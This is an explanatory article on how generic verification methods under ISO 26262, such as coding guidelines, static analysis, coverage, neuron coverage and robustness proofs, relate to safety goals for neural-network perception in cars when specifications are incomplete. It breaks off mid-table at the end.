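# Generic Software Verification and Vehicle Safety Goals When the Specification Is Incomplete

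## From a vehicle hazard to a software requirement, and where the specification gap opens

Software verification means checking a program against stated requirements. Some requirements apply to every program: it should not crash, it should not read memory outside its own data, and its developers should have tested each of its branches at least once. Checks of these requirements are generic because an engineer can run them without knowing what the software is for. Car makers and their suppliers use generic checks on vehicle software, including the software around neural networks that find pedestrians, lane markings and traffic signs in camera images. These networks are learned components, meaning their behaviour comes from training on example data rather than from rules that someone wrote.

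Passing these checks does not by itself show that a vehicle meets its safety goals, the top-level requirements that keep the risk from each hazard acceptable. A generic check can show that software is free of one class of defect, but a detector free of that defect can still miss a stop sign. Engineers also need a statement of what the component must do in a specific vehicle on specific roads, and nobody has written that statement in full for perception tasks. The specification gap is the difference between what people intend the component to do and what they have written down.

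### The requirement chain in ISO 26262

In 2011, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 26262, its standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The standard, revised in 2018, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. To apply this definition, it prescribes steps that lead from hazards on the road to individual pieces of hardware and software. This section uses the example of a car that drives itself through a town and must stop at stop signs.

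The chain starts with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list the ways in which the vehicle's behaviour could hurt someone and combine each with a driving situation. For example, entering a junction without stopping is a hazard, which becomes a hazardous event when combined with approaching cross traffic. The team rates each event on severity of injury (S0 to S3), exposure, or how often the situation arises (E0 to E4), and controllability, or how likely a driver is to prevent the harm (C0 to C3). These ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). Events below A are classed as QM ("quality management"), for which ordinary development practice is enough. ASIL D requires the top rating on all three scales, and lowering any rating by one step generally lowers the result by one level.

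A side impact at a junction can kill, and a car in town meets junctions constantly, so a team might well rate the event S3 for severity and E4 for exposure. The controllability rating depends on whether a driver is ready to intervene. The team can defend C2 if an attentive driver has a foot near the brake, which gives ASIL C. With nobody at the wheel, the rating becomes C3 and the result ASIL D, even though the camera, network and junction are the same. Two competent teams can disagree about these ratings because they require judgement.

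The next step is to set a safety goal, which here could be that the vehicle must stop before entering any junction where a stop sign applies to its lane. The goal has the same ASIL as the hazardous event, and the requirements derived from it inherit that level. A requirement may have a lower level if redundant and sufficiently independent components share it, such as a camera-based detector and a stored map of sign positions. The ASIL determines how rigorous the developers' work must be, including which test techniques they use and what kind of documentation they produce.

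*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes how engineers then refine the goal into functional requirements, technical requirements and finally hardware and software requirements. In the example, a functional requirement would be that the vehicle recognises every applicable stop sign early enough to brake for it (quantifying "early enough" is a separate problem). Technical requirements divide that job among a camera that supplies images, a detector that reports the signs in them, a tracker that combines the reports from successive images, and a planner that commands the brakes. At the software level, the tracker might be required to pass a sign to the planner once the detector has found it in three consecutive images.

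Engineers draw this process as a V, with refinement down the left side and integration and testing up the right. At each step down, they verify the new design against the specification one level above. The results go into a safety argument, which ISO 26262 calls a safety case. A reviewer can use this document to trace a piece of software back through its requirements to the hazard that motivated it. According to Salay and Czarnecki, the approach rests on the principle that adequate rigour in development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It does not depend on measuring how often the software errs.

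An engineer verifies the tracker by confirming that it passes on a sign after exactly three consecutive detections. Validation checks whether the three-image rule, and the system built around it, stops the car in time. If a parked lorry hides the sign until the car is close, the camera may detect it in only two consecutive images before the car reaches the line. The tracker then follows its specification by not passing on the sign, and the car drives into the junction.

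Generic checks verify code against a requirement that all programs share. A proof that the detector's code never reads past the end of an image buffer is useful, but it doesn't depend on what the code is for. "The detector reports a stop sign partly covered by a branch" is an application-specific requirement, and nobody can check it without first deciding how much of the sign may be hidden.

Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of ISO 26262 still applies when nobody can supply requirements of that second sort. The software part of the standard lists 83 methods, from coding guidelines to integration tests. They judged which of the verification and testing methods an engineer could still use without a specification. They weighted each method 1 if the standard recommends it and 2 if it highly recommends it, then averaged the weighted share of usable methods over the four ASILs. With no specification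 but a readable implementation, the share was 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing. With a specification but an implementation that people cannot interpret, it was 0.26 for verification and 0.97 for testing.

A neural network that detects stop signs has both handicaps. A method can apply to it unchanged only if neither handicap rules that method out, so at most 0.26 of the weighted verification methods and 0.52 of the testing methods qualify. These figures show how heavily the standard relies on having a specification, but they do not measure how many dangerous faults the remaining methods would find. They count recommended methods and depend on the two researchers' judgement of each one.

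### What the gap is, and why perception has one

The concept of a specification gap comes from work on safety requirements for self-driving vehicles. *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Bergenhem, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) argued that the tasks of such vehicles are partly defined implicitly, which makes it harder to make the case that the safety requirements at each phase of ISO 26262 are complete and correct. The paper called this problem a semantic gap. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) quotes its definition, "The gap between intended and specified functionality", which opens when people's implicit and ambiguous intentions are more diverse than the explicit specification.

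Salay and Czarnecki call the gap a lack of specification, while Burton and Herd also write of specification insufficiencies, a term close to the wording of ISO 21448, a companion standard to ISO 26262. The ISO term is narrower, since an omission counts as an insufficiency only if it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. If nobody has decided whether the detector should report a stop sign lying in the back of a pickup truck, the specification has a gap. That gap becomes an insufficiency in ISO's sense if it might cause a car to brake hard in moving traffic. In *Bridging the Semantic Gap between Autonomous Vehicle Requirements and Complex Sensor Data*, Woodlief uses "semantic gap" in another sense, for the distance between vehicle requirements and raw sensor data.

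Burton and Herd also give a formula that helps to locate the omissions. It treats the safety requirement on a learned component as a contract:

for every input i in I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here I is the set of possible inputs, M is the trained model, A is a set of assumptions about the surroundings and the rest of the system, and G is what must be true of the model's output when those assumptions hold. For the stop-sign detector, A might include a clean lens and a road inside the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions engineers designed the function for. G might be that the output marks every applicable stop sign.

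Each term can be incomplete. No team can describe every image a camera will deliver, so I and A are incomplete. The guarantee has to be expressed as measurable properties, such as the share of signs found and the share of reports that are correct, and the team may discover which properties matter only during testing or in service. Assumptions that held during design can also become false, for example when a city adopts a new kind of temporary sign. Burton and Herd add that people may disagree about the aim itself. A detector tuned to miss fewer signs will usually report more signs that do not exist, and each false report risks a rear-end collision. Somebody has to decide how to balance these risks, because image analysis cannot settle the question.

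Perception is harder to specify. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) take up a question Spanfelner and colleagues had raised about the standard, which is how to specify pedestrian recognition. Defining a pedestrian as "an upright figure on two legs" excludes a wheelchair user and a child crouching over a toy, and includes a shop-window mannequin. Each correction leads to another exception. Salay and colleagues cite evidence that rules, in the sense of necessary and sufficient conditions, only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", and that people also need examples. They suggest that some functions of this kind may be "inherently unspecifiable". Burton and Herd make the related point that a camera image is an array of pixel values, while "pedestrian" is a higher-level concept that none of the individual values represents.

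The specification gap is narrower for stop signs than for pedestrians, because road authorities define a sign's shape, colour and lettering, and engineers can therefore say precisely what an undamaged sign is. But the detector also has to deal with images of signs that have faded, that face a side road, or that a crossing guard is holding up, and with photographs of signs on billboards. Whether the car must stop depends on facts that the road authorities' definition does not contain.

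Some requirements can still be clear. Salay and colleagues point out that "identify pedestrians" is abstract but can be complete at its own level, and that engineers can trace it to a hazard. Engineers can also carefully specify the data they want to collect and write partial specifications, which are precise constraints that every correct output must satisfy, such as an upper limit on a pedestrian's height. They cannot write the step in between, a rule that assigns the right output to every image. Under ISO 26262, they would verify the software unit against its requirement at that step.

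### Why a training set does not fill the gap

In practice, developers use a training set in place of the rule, a large collection of images in which people have marked the stop signs. The trained network then follows whatever rule it learned from those images. The collection resembles a specification because its labels show what people want in each image.

Salay and Czarnecki reject substituting a collection of labelled examples for a specification. A specification is valuable for safety because it covers a whole class of cases, possibly an infinite one. "Report any stop sign facing the vehicle within this distance" applies even to images that nobody has taken yet. A collection of ten million labelled images gives the right answer only for those images. Any claim about a new image requires assuming that it resembles the earlier ones in the respects that matter, and the collection cannot establish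 that. Nothing guarantees that the sample is representative, and even a representative sample may contain too few dangerous cases, because those are often rare. The scenes that vehicles meet can also change over the years, so that the sample no longer reflects them.

Training cannot replace verification either. It adjusts the network to match its examples as closely as the network's structure allows, so a high score on those examples mostly shows that training worked. The network may still rely on incidental features. If most of the signs in the training set stood on grey metal posts in front of hedges, the network could learn to respond partly to the posts and hedges, even if every example was labelled correctly.

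### Where the gap comes from

The environment is one of three causes Burton and Herd give for the gap, because it is too complex and unpredictable to describe in advance. For example, storms bend signs, and road crews put up temporary ones. Another cause is the complexity of the system and of its interactions with other machines and people. A map may still record a sign removed last week, while a detector correctly detects no sign there. Each can meet its own requirements, but someone still has to specify what the car does when they disagree.

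The remaining cause is the transfer of decisions from people to machines. A driver who meets a stop sign lying flat beside a junction can work out what happened and stop anyway. An automated system lacks that understanding of context, so designers must foresee the case or rely on the system to handle it without instructions. *Defining Autonomous Functions Using Iterative Hazard Analysis and Requirements Refinement* describes how the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 divided responsibility. Safety work covered each function as defined, and the driver was responsible for everything else. Specifications of driver-assistance functions had gaps too, but these mattered less because the driver could override the system and the driver's ability gave a rough reference for acceptable risk. Drivers are less able to fill either role from Level 3 upward on SAE International's scale of driving automation, where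 the system performs the whole driving task while it is active.

None of the three causes involves neural networks. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) build on that observation in their position paper, *What's Really Different with AI?*. They argue that researchers and standards bodies separate "AI" and "non-AI" safety problems too sharply, and that many supposed AI problems come from the open environment and would affect any automated vehicle, however it was built. The problems they attribute to AI itself are the difficulties of datasets and labels, the opacity of large models, and the large changes in output that small changes in input can produce.

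Nolte and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical car passing a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out from between them. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users, and the hazardous behaviour is to keep following the lane at a speed that leaves no time to brake. They trace this behaviour to a specification that omitted occluded areas where a pedestrian might be standing. They repair the specification at the vehicle level by adding occlusions to the car's model of the world and requiring the car to respond to hidden road users. They can derive a requirement for the learned component only after this repair, namely that the training data must contain labelled occluded areas.

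The case is invented and is not evidence of how often real specifications fail in this way, but the reasoning holds up. The requirement about occlusion would still be missing if the network were replaced with hand-written code. Once someone has noticed the gap, an engineer can close it with a sentence. Bergenhem and colleagues proposed amending ISO 26262 with additional refinement steps, and such steps could plausibly catch this kind of omission. They would help much less with defining what counts as a pedestrian in an image, because engineers already know that this definition is missing and do not know how to write it.

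The difficulty of specifying perception predates neural networks, and Salay and Czarnecki observe that it drove engineers to machine learning. The author of a conventional sign detector had to write an explicit rule, perhaps a red, eight-sided region above a certain size, and a reviewer could read the rule and object that it fails for a sign half covered in snow. But a trained network has no such rule to read, and a system can reach the road without anyone having tried to write one.

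### What the three standards cover

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken camera, a memory fault or a programming error in the tracker. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), notes that the ISO 26262 series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. It attributes them to functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings of specification or performance that certain road conditions expose. The standard applies, for example, to a bug-free detector that misses a faded sign at dusk, and it explicitly includes functions that use machine learning. Salay and Czarnecki wrote that the version in preparation in 2018 handled such limitations through hazard analysis and vehicle-level tests, but set no requirements for software development comparable to those of ISO 26262.

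*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts and extends both standards for a vehicle's AI elements. It covers how to derive safety requirements for those elements, manage their data, verify and validate them, and build the argument that connects the evidence. ISO lists it as due for revision and gave ISO 21448 the same status in October 2025. ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. As Nolte and colleagues point out, a team can begin its AI safety work only after someone has analysed the vehicle's hazards and written system-level requirements. If those requirements omit the pedestrian behind the parked van, the team has no vehicle-level requirement from which to derive the missing labels.

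## Checks on program code that need no knowledge of the task

*DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022), a report on developing software together with the evidence for certifying it, divides the properties required of safety-critical software into generic and specific ones. Generic properties, such as freedom from deadlock, type violations and runtime errors, apply to a broad class of systems. Specific properties, such as the accuracy of navigational data, depend on what a particular system is meant to do. Because a tool for checking generic properties works on any program, its makers can spread the cost of showing that it is trustworthy over many projects.

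Some properties fall between those that need knowledge of the task and those that don't. Shankar and colleagues also label values with the quantities they represent, such as ground speed or air speed, and check that the requirements, design and code use the labels consistently. In a sign detector, the same technique could catch code that passes a distance in pixels to a function that takes metres. The check needs no description of the task, but someone has to write the labels.

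### Coding guidelines

A guideline checker reads source code and lists the places that break a rule. The best-known rules for vehicles are MISRA C, which a group of car makers, suppliers and consultancies first published in 1998. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the current edition of the software part of ISO 26262, gives MISRA C as an example of a coding guideline. C permits many risky constructs, and the rules exclude some of them. One rule bars functions from calling themselves, because each nested call uses more memory. Another requires a final "else" after a chain of "else if" tests, which makes the programmer decide what happens in the remaining cases.

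Other rules help human readers. Salay and colleagues give the example of a ban on using one variable name for several things, which reduces confusion that can hide a bug from a reviewer. A clean result shows that the code follows the rules the tool can check, but the code may still contain the errors those rules are meant to prevent. For example, a program without recursion can still run out of memory.

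### Static analysis for runtime errors

A runtime error is an operation that goes wrong while the program runs, such as a division by zero or an access outside an array. Testing finds such an error only if a test triggers it. Abstract interpretation can cover all inputs at once. It examines the code without running it and computes, for each point in the program, a set that includes every value a variable could have there.

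The following loop clears the scores of ten candidate signs:

```c
float score[10];
int i = 0;
while (i < 10) {
    score[i] = 0.0f;
    i = i + 1;
}
```

The valid indices are 0 to 9. An analyser that uses intervals records only the lowest and highest possible value of `i`:

1. Before the loop, `i` is in [0, 0].
2. The test `i < 10` lets this value through, and the body raises it to [1, 1]. The analyser merges this result with the starting value, so `i` is now in [0, 1] at the top of the loop.
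3. Another pass gives [0, 2], then [0, 3], and so on up to [0, 10].
4. At [0, 10], the test lets only [0, 9] into the body. Adding one gives [1, 10], and merging this with [0, 0] gives [0, 10] again. Further passes change nothing, so the analyser has reached a fixpoint.

Inside the body, `i` is therefore in [0, 9], so every index is valid and the analyser raises no alarm. If the programmer had written `i <= 10`, the interval inside the body would be [0, 10], and the analyser would report a possible access to `score[10]`, which does not exist. To save time on long loops, practical tools jump to a very large upper bound and then use the loop test to lower it.

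The absence of an alarm proves that the program has none of the kinds of error the tool covers, provided the tool's assumptions about inputs and hardware are true. The analysis is sound, meaning that the interval after each operation contains every value that real executions can produce, and possibly others. If an index could fall outside the array, the interval would therefore include it and the tool would raise an alarm.

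The same caution produces false alarms. Suppose the body also sets `j = 9 - i` and then reads `score[i + j]`. The sum is always 9, so the access is safe. But the analyser has stored separate intervals, [0, 9] for `i` and [0, 9] for `j`, and adding them gives [0, 18], so it raises an alarm about an error that cannot happen. An analyser that also tracks linear equations between variables could record that `i + j = 9`, but it would need more computation.

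No tool can be sound, always finish, and avoid false alarms on all programs. Cousot (2021) notes in *Abstract interpretation* that finite mechanical proofs must fail on infinitely many programs. Some methods fail by running out of memory or needing human help, while sound static analysis always finishes with a correct result that may be inconclusive.

### Runtime error detection on production vehicle code

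Hecking-Harbusch, Quante and Schlund (2023) studied how much difficulty this causes in practice at Bosch, the automotive supplier, in *Formal Runtime Error Detection During Development in the Automotive Industry*. Analysing a complete system is slow and possible only late in development, when repairs are expensive. Analysing one module at a time is possible early, but the analyser has no information about how the rest of the software will use the module. For example, if a function divides by a value that another module supplies, the analyser has to allow for that value being zero.

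To solve this, they gave the analyser contracts, which are short statements about the values that pass between modules. Software generated most of these contracts. If the analysis of one module shows that a function always returns at least 1, the framework stores that fact and uses it when analysing any module that divides by the result. It repeats the process over all modules until the contracts stop changing.

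The team tried the framework on three subsystems under development, using Astrée, a commercial abstract interpretation tool, for the analysis. They compared a run on the complete subsystem with module-level runs that used more and more contracts. The table gives the number of alarms and, in brackets, the share of the code that the analysis reached.

| Subsystem | Complete subsystem | Modules, type information only | With inferred contracts | With hand-written contracts too |
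|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance (17,000 lines of C) | 131 (83.7%) | 131 (90.4%) | 108 (89.4%) | 102 (89.4%) |
| Braking (6,000 lines of C++) | 21 (64.8%) | 92 (93.8%) | 12 (99.3%) | not needed |
| Cruise control (7,000 lines of C++) | 190 (75.8%) | 304 (99.8%) | 301 (99.8%) | 173 (99.8%) |

Inferred contracts were enough for braking, where interface descriptions supplied some of them. They barely helped cruise control, whose modules depend on one another in complicated ways, until experts added 13 contracts by hand. Analysing a separate control program of about two million lines as a whole took more than three days at low precision, and the team gave up on a high-precision run after several weeks. Analysing it module by module took 12 hours.

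These results come from the framework's own developers, on code they could not publish. No subsystem reached zero alarms, so an engineer would have to judge the remaining ones before claiming that the code has no runtime errors. In a shared library of about one million lines, roughly 10% of alarms required a change to the code, a share that Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues describe as remarkably high for this kind of analysis in industry. It includes alarms for functions that are safe only if used correctly. For example, one function returns `Curve[i]` from an array of ten elements without checking `i`. Even if every existing caller passes a valid index, a future one might not.

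The contracts are not meant to establish what the software achieves. For example, the paper's contract for a square-root function requires an input of at least zero and guarantees an output of at least zero, so a function that always returned zero would satisfy it.

### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of a program a set of tests has executed. A tool adds counters to the code, runs the tests and reports what they missed. According to Verifysoft's *ISO 26262 Road Vehicles*, a page from a vendor of such tools, the standard uses coverage to judge how complete the test cases are, with the type of coverage depending on the ASIL. Consider a line in the tracker:

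```c
if (confidence > 0.5 && width > 12) pass_on(sign);
```

- Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement. One test in which both conditions are true is enough.
- Branch coverage requires every decision to come out both true and false. This takes a second test in which the tracker does not pass on the sign.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Here it takes three tests: both conditions true, only the confidence too low, and only the width too small.

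MC/DC needs far fewer tests than trying every combination. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations, but eleven tests can be enough for MC/DC.

Low coverage means that tests are missing or that some code can never run, but full coverage shows only that the code ran. If the confidence threshold should have been 0.3, the same three tests would still give 100%, and so would tests whose results nobody looked at. An engineer can measure coverage without a specification, but has to know the right answers to tell whether the tests passed.

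### Timing, memory use and interference

Code can compute the right result too late. Worst-case execution time analysis uses the compiled program and a model of the processor to calculate an upper bound on how long the program can run. A similar analysis bounds the memory the program needs for its stack, which holds the data of functions in progress. New Eagle's *Software Integrity for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a vendor's slide deck, lists both among the verification activities for ISO 26262.

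The time bound can be calculated without knowledge of the task, but setting an acceptable limit for it requires that knowledge. A bound of 40 milliseconds means that a car at 50 km/h travels up to 0.56 metres while the detector processes one image. Whether that is acceptable depends on the camera's range and the car's brakes.

Programs that share a processor can also disturb one another. A fault in the entertainment system might overwrite the tracker's count of detections or keep the processor busy when the detector should be running. The 2018 edition has an annex on freedom from such interference. Engineers don't need to know what the programs calculate to test whether the hardware blocks a forbidden write or whether the operating system gives each program its share of processor time.

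### Which of the methods in ISO 26262 need a specification

Salay and Czarnecki list 83 methods from the 2011 edition, including all of these kinds of check. They group the methods into 16 categories by their place in development. Based on their descriptions, the methods can also be roughly sorted by whether they need a functional specification, which states what the software should do.

| Need for a functional specification | Categories | Methods |
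|---|---|---|
| None | Coding guidelines (8), design notations (7), design and coding practices (17), coverage metrics (5) | 37 |
| Partial | Detecting errors during operation (6) and handling them (4) | 10 |
| Full, for most methods | Verifying the architecture and unit design (15), unit and integration tests (10), deriving test cases (8), final verification of the safety requirements (3) | 36 |

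Error handling is in the middle because some of it, such as codes that correct corrupted data, works for any software, while checking that a value is plausible requires knowing which values are. The bottom row also has exceptions. AbsInt, the company that sells Astrée, notes that the methods for verifying unit design include control flow analysis and data flow analysis. An engineer can run both without requirements. Such exceptions help to explain why Salay and Czarnecki estimated that about half of the weighted verification methods still apply to software with no specification.

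Most of the 37 methods in the top row prevent faults. Engineers find faults mainly through verification and testing, which Salay and Czarnecki call the "heart and soul" of safety assurance. Most verification and testing methods are in the bottom row.

A recount for the 2018 edition would give a different total. That edition renamed "software unit testing" to "software unit verification" and put the review, analysis and testing methods for a unit into one table. It also recommends abstract interpretation for proving the absence of runtime errors. The main changes listed in its foreword include new guidance on model-based development, software safety analysis and fault tolerance, but none on machine learning. A team may replace a recommended method with one not in the tables if it can justify the choice. None of this affects which methods need a specification. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition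 in November 2024.

### The code that runs a neural network

A neural network in a car consists of ordinary program code and a large file of weights, which are numbers set by training. Salay and colleagues judged that about 40% of the standard's methods for single software units do not apply to a trained model, because they concern code. For example, a rule against reusing variable names cannot apply to a model, which has no variable names. These methods all still apply to the code that loads the weights and does the arithmetic.

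*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes, describes a preliminary experiment of this kind on YOLO, a publicly available object detector used in an early prototype of a self-driving golf buggy. The researchers ran Polyspace Bug Finder on its C and C++ code, including the training code, the image and matrix routines and third-party webcam software, and checked it against the mandatory MISRA 2012 rules. The tool flagged potential divisions by zero in the training code and other issues that could affect reliability and safety, though these warnings were not confirmed defects. The experiment covered only the source code, so it could not show how well YOLO recognises objects.

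Structural coverage has less to offer here. Much of the work in an image network consists of convolutions, in which a small grid of weights slides across the image. At each position the program multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. A step known as ReLU then replaces negative sums with zero. For an image of `H` rows and `W` columns and a grid of nine weights, the whole routine is short:

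```c
void conv_relu(const float *img, const float *w, float *out) {
    for (int y = 0; y < H - 2; y++)
        for (int x = 0; x < W - 2; x++) {
            float s = 0.0f;
            for (int r = 0; r < 3; r++)
                for (int c = 0; c < 3; c++)
                    s += w[3*r + c] * img[(y + r)*W + (x + c)];
            if (s < 0.0f) s = 0.0f;
            out[y*(W - 2) + x] = s;
        }
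}
```

A grid whose rows each hold the weights −1, 0 and 1 responds to vertical edges. If black pixels are 0 and white pixels are 1, an image that is black on the left and white on the right gives sums of 3 along the edge and 0 elsewhere. No sum is negative, so the statement `s = 0.0f` after the test never runs. The mirror image gives −3 along the edge, so the statement runs. Together, the two images cover every statement and branch. A single image of a wide white stripe on a black background does the same, because it has both kinds of edge. It also achieves full MC/DC, because every decision in the routine has only one condition.

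Neither image contains a stop sign. Reversing the sign of every weight makes the routine respond to the opposite edges, yet the stripe still gives 100% coverage. A complete network runs code like this repeatedly with different weights, so a well-trained detector and a useless one can execute the same lines. In a conventional detector with explicit tests for a red colour and eight sides, full branch coverage would at least require images that pass and fail each test. Here those distinctions are in the weights, and the counters do not record them. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, a literature review with workshops among Swedish automotive experts, conclude that source code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing are not applicable to deep networks. That is true of the learned behaviour, but both methods still work on the routine above.

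Abstract interpretation gives a stronger result on the same routine. In the innermost loop, `y + r` lies between 0 and `H − 1`, and `x + c` between 0 and `W − 1`. The index into the image therefore lies between 0 and `H × W − 1`, exactly the range of valid pixel indices. If the caller supplies arrays of the right size, this holds for every image and every set of weights, including weights from future training.

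This kind of proof matters because a C or C++ program that writes outside an array has undefined behaviour, so the language definition no longer restricts what it may do. If the loop over `y` ran one step too far, the routine would write past the end of `out` and might overwrite a weight in the next layer. The car would then run a different network from the one its developers trained and tested. The error might also be harmless on the developers' workstation and appear only in the vehicle, where another compiler has arranged the memory differently. A measured detection rate, or a mathematical proof about the trained weights, applies to the vehicle only if its code performs the computation that the engineers measured or analysed.

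## Checks on a trained network that need no knowledge of the task

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Like the convolution routine above, each neuron computes a weighted sum and then applies a simple function such as ReLU. The result is the neuron's activation, which goes to the next layer.

Code coverage tools ignore these values, so researchers have developed generic checks that examine them. Neuron coverage measures which neurons a set of tests activates. Robustness verification tries to prove that small changes to an input cannot change the network's answer. An engineer can run both on a stop-sign detector without specifying what a stop sign is.

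### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017), a paper on automated testing of neural networks, introduced neuron coverage. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes it as the counterpart of statement coverage:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold t in at least one test) / (all neurons)

In a network with four neurons and an activation threshold of 0.25, one test image produces the activations 0.9, 0.0, 0.4 and 0.1, and another produces 0.0, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. Together they activate the first three neurons, so coverage is 75%. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 raises coverage to 100% without any new test.

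In *DeepXplore*, the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three different networks. *DeepXplore* also compared neuron coverage with line coverage of the Python code, using ten random test inputs per network, and concluded that neuron coverage is a much better measure of a test set's thoroughness. The comparison shows that neuron coverage can distinguish test sets that code coverage cannot, but it does not establish that test sets with higher neuron coverage find more faults.

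Later criteria are finer. DeepGauge, for example, records the range of each neuron's activations during training, divides it into sections, then counts how many sections the tests reach and checks whether any test goes beyond the range. Other researchers defined four versions of MC/DC for networks. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, the idea behind such criteria is that neuron states that familiar inputs rarely produce are more likely to accompany errors on unfamiliar inputs. That is plausible for a sign detector, since a snow-covered sign might well produce activations that summer images never did.

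*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. The study took subsets of test inputs for several networks, measured each subset's coverage by seven criteria, and counted the faults it revealed. It then calculated the Spearman correlation between coverage and faults, which is 1 if subsets with more coverage always reveal more faults and near 0 if the two are unrelated. One criterion, which measures how far the activations in a test are from those in training, had no statistically significant correlation with faults on any dataset or network. Another had none on three of the networks.

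Other experiments had similar results. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that coverage has limited correlation with a network's robustness. *D-Score* (2023) cites evaluations in which higher neuron coverage reduced the number of defects detected and made the test images less natural.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) re-examined an earlier comparison of two ways to generate tests. Coverage-driven methods alter inputs to activate more neurons, while gradient-based methods calculate which small alterations will most increase the network's error. The coverage-driven methods were less effective, but retraining with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven methods found, which suggests that the two find partly different defects.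 Coverage may still be useful for generating extra tests, even if the score is a poor measure of whether testing is complete.

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed NLC, a coverage score meant to improve on earlier ones by accounting for how the activations in a layer vary together, and reported strong results. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC can fall when a tester adds a test and can change with the order of the tests, neither of which should happen with a coverage measure. They also question how Yuan and colleagues ranked the test sets they used to evaluate NLC.

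As with code coverage, a better formula would still not check whether the output is correct. If an engineer reversed the weights of the last layer, the detector would report a sign only where it had previously reported none, but the coverage of all earlier layers would stay the same. The fault counts in these experiments also don't measure danger. A missed stop sign at a busy junction and a missed sign in an empty car park both count as wrong predictions, and the hazard analysis is needed to determine which is more dangerous.

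### Local robustness

Robustness verification considers a whole neighbourhood of an input at once. A classifier is locally robust at an input x, with radius ε, if:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, class(x′) = class(x)

Here x is an image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest difference between x and x′ in any single value. All the values may therefore change at once, each by up to ε in either direction.

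Interest in robustness began when Szegedy and colleagues found that input changes too small for a person to see could alter the answers of highly accurate networks. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car's vision unit that fails to recognise pedestrians because of such changes, and say the problem remains unsolved. Robustness verification thus addresses one of the few difficulties that Nolte and colleagues attribute to AI itself.

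Testing cannot check every image in the neighbourhood. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, a radius of 8/255 allows up to 17 levels for each value, so the number of images can have more than 15,000 digits. A proof therefore has to cover all of them together.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest such proof applies the interval analysis from the previous section to the network's arithmetic. For example, a toy network has two inputs, x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.2, one hidden neuron, h = ReLU(x1 − x2), and a score of h − 0.1. A positive score means "stop sign". For the original input, h is 0.4 and the score is 0.3.

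With ε = 0.1, the calculation goes as follows:

1. x1 lies in [0.5, 0.7] and x2 in [0.1, 0.3].
2. The smallest possible difference x1 − x2 is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the largest is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.
3. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so h lies in [0.2, 0.6].
4. The score lies in [0.1, 0.5]. It is always positive, which certifies the class "stop sign" for the whole neighbourhood.

With ε = 0.2, x1 lies in [0.4, 0.8] and x2 in [0.0, 0.4]. The difference and h both lie in [0.0, 0.8], and the score lies in [−0.1, 0.7]. Because this interval includes negative values, the method cannot certify the class. The network is in fact not robust at this ε, since x1 = x2 = 0.4 gives a score of −0.1. The lowest possible difference is 0.4 − 2ε, so the network is robust at this input for any ε below 0.15.

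The intervals can be too wide, as they were for `i + j` in the earlier loop. Suppose a network gives "stop" the score x1 + 0.1 and "yield" the score x1, so the stop score is always higher by 0.1. If x1 is in [0.5, 0.7], the intervals are [0.6, 0.8] for stop and [0.5, 0.7] for yield. They overlap, so a tool that compares only the intervals cannot show that stop always scores higher. Such errors build up from layer to layer.

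More precise tools bound each neuron by linear expressions in the inputs. In this example, x1 then cancels out when the tool subtracts one score from the other. If the bounds are still too loose, the tool can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, for instance one where a neuron's sum is negative and ReLU outputs zero, and one where the sum is positive and ReLU passes it through unchanged. In principle, branch and bound can always reach an answer for ReLU networks, but the number of cases can double with each split. Verification is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known method is fast on all of them.

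A certificate may also not hold in the car, because many verifiers use exact real arithmetic, while the car's computer rounds after each operation. Cordeiro and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard, who found inputs that violate such certificates once rounding is taken into account. One tool, PyRAT, allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The tools also analyse a copy of the network in a standard exchange format, and the conversion to that format is still largely manual and unverified.

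### Which properties of a network are generic

Cordeiro and colleagues divide the properties that people try to verify into three categories. The last column of the table, added here, shows whether an engineer can state the property without knowing the task.

| Category | What it constrains | Example | Generic? |
|---|---|---|---|
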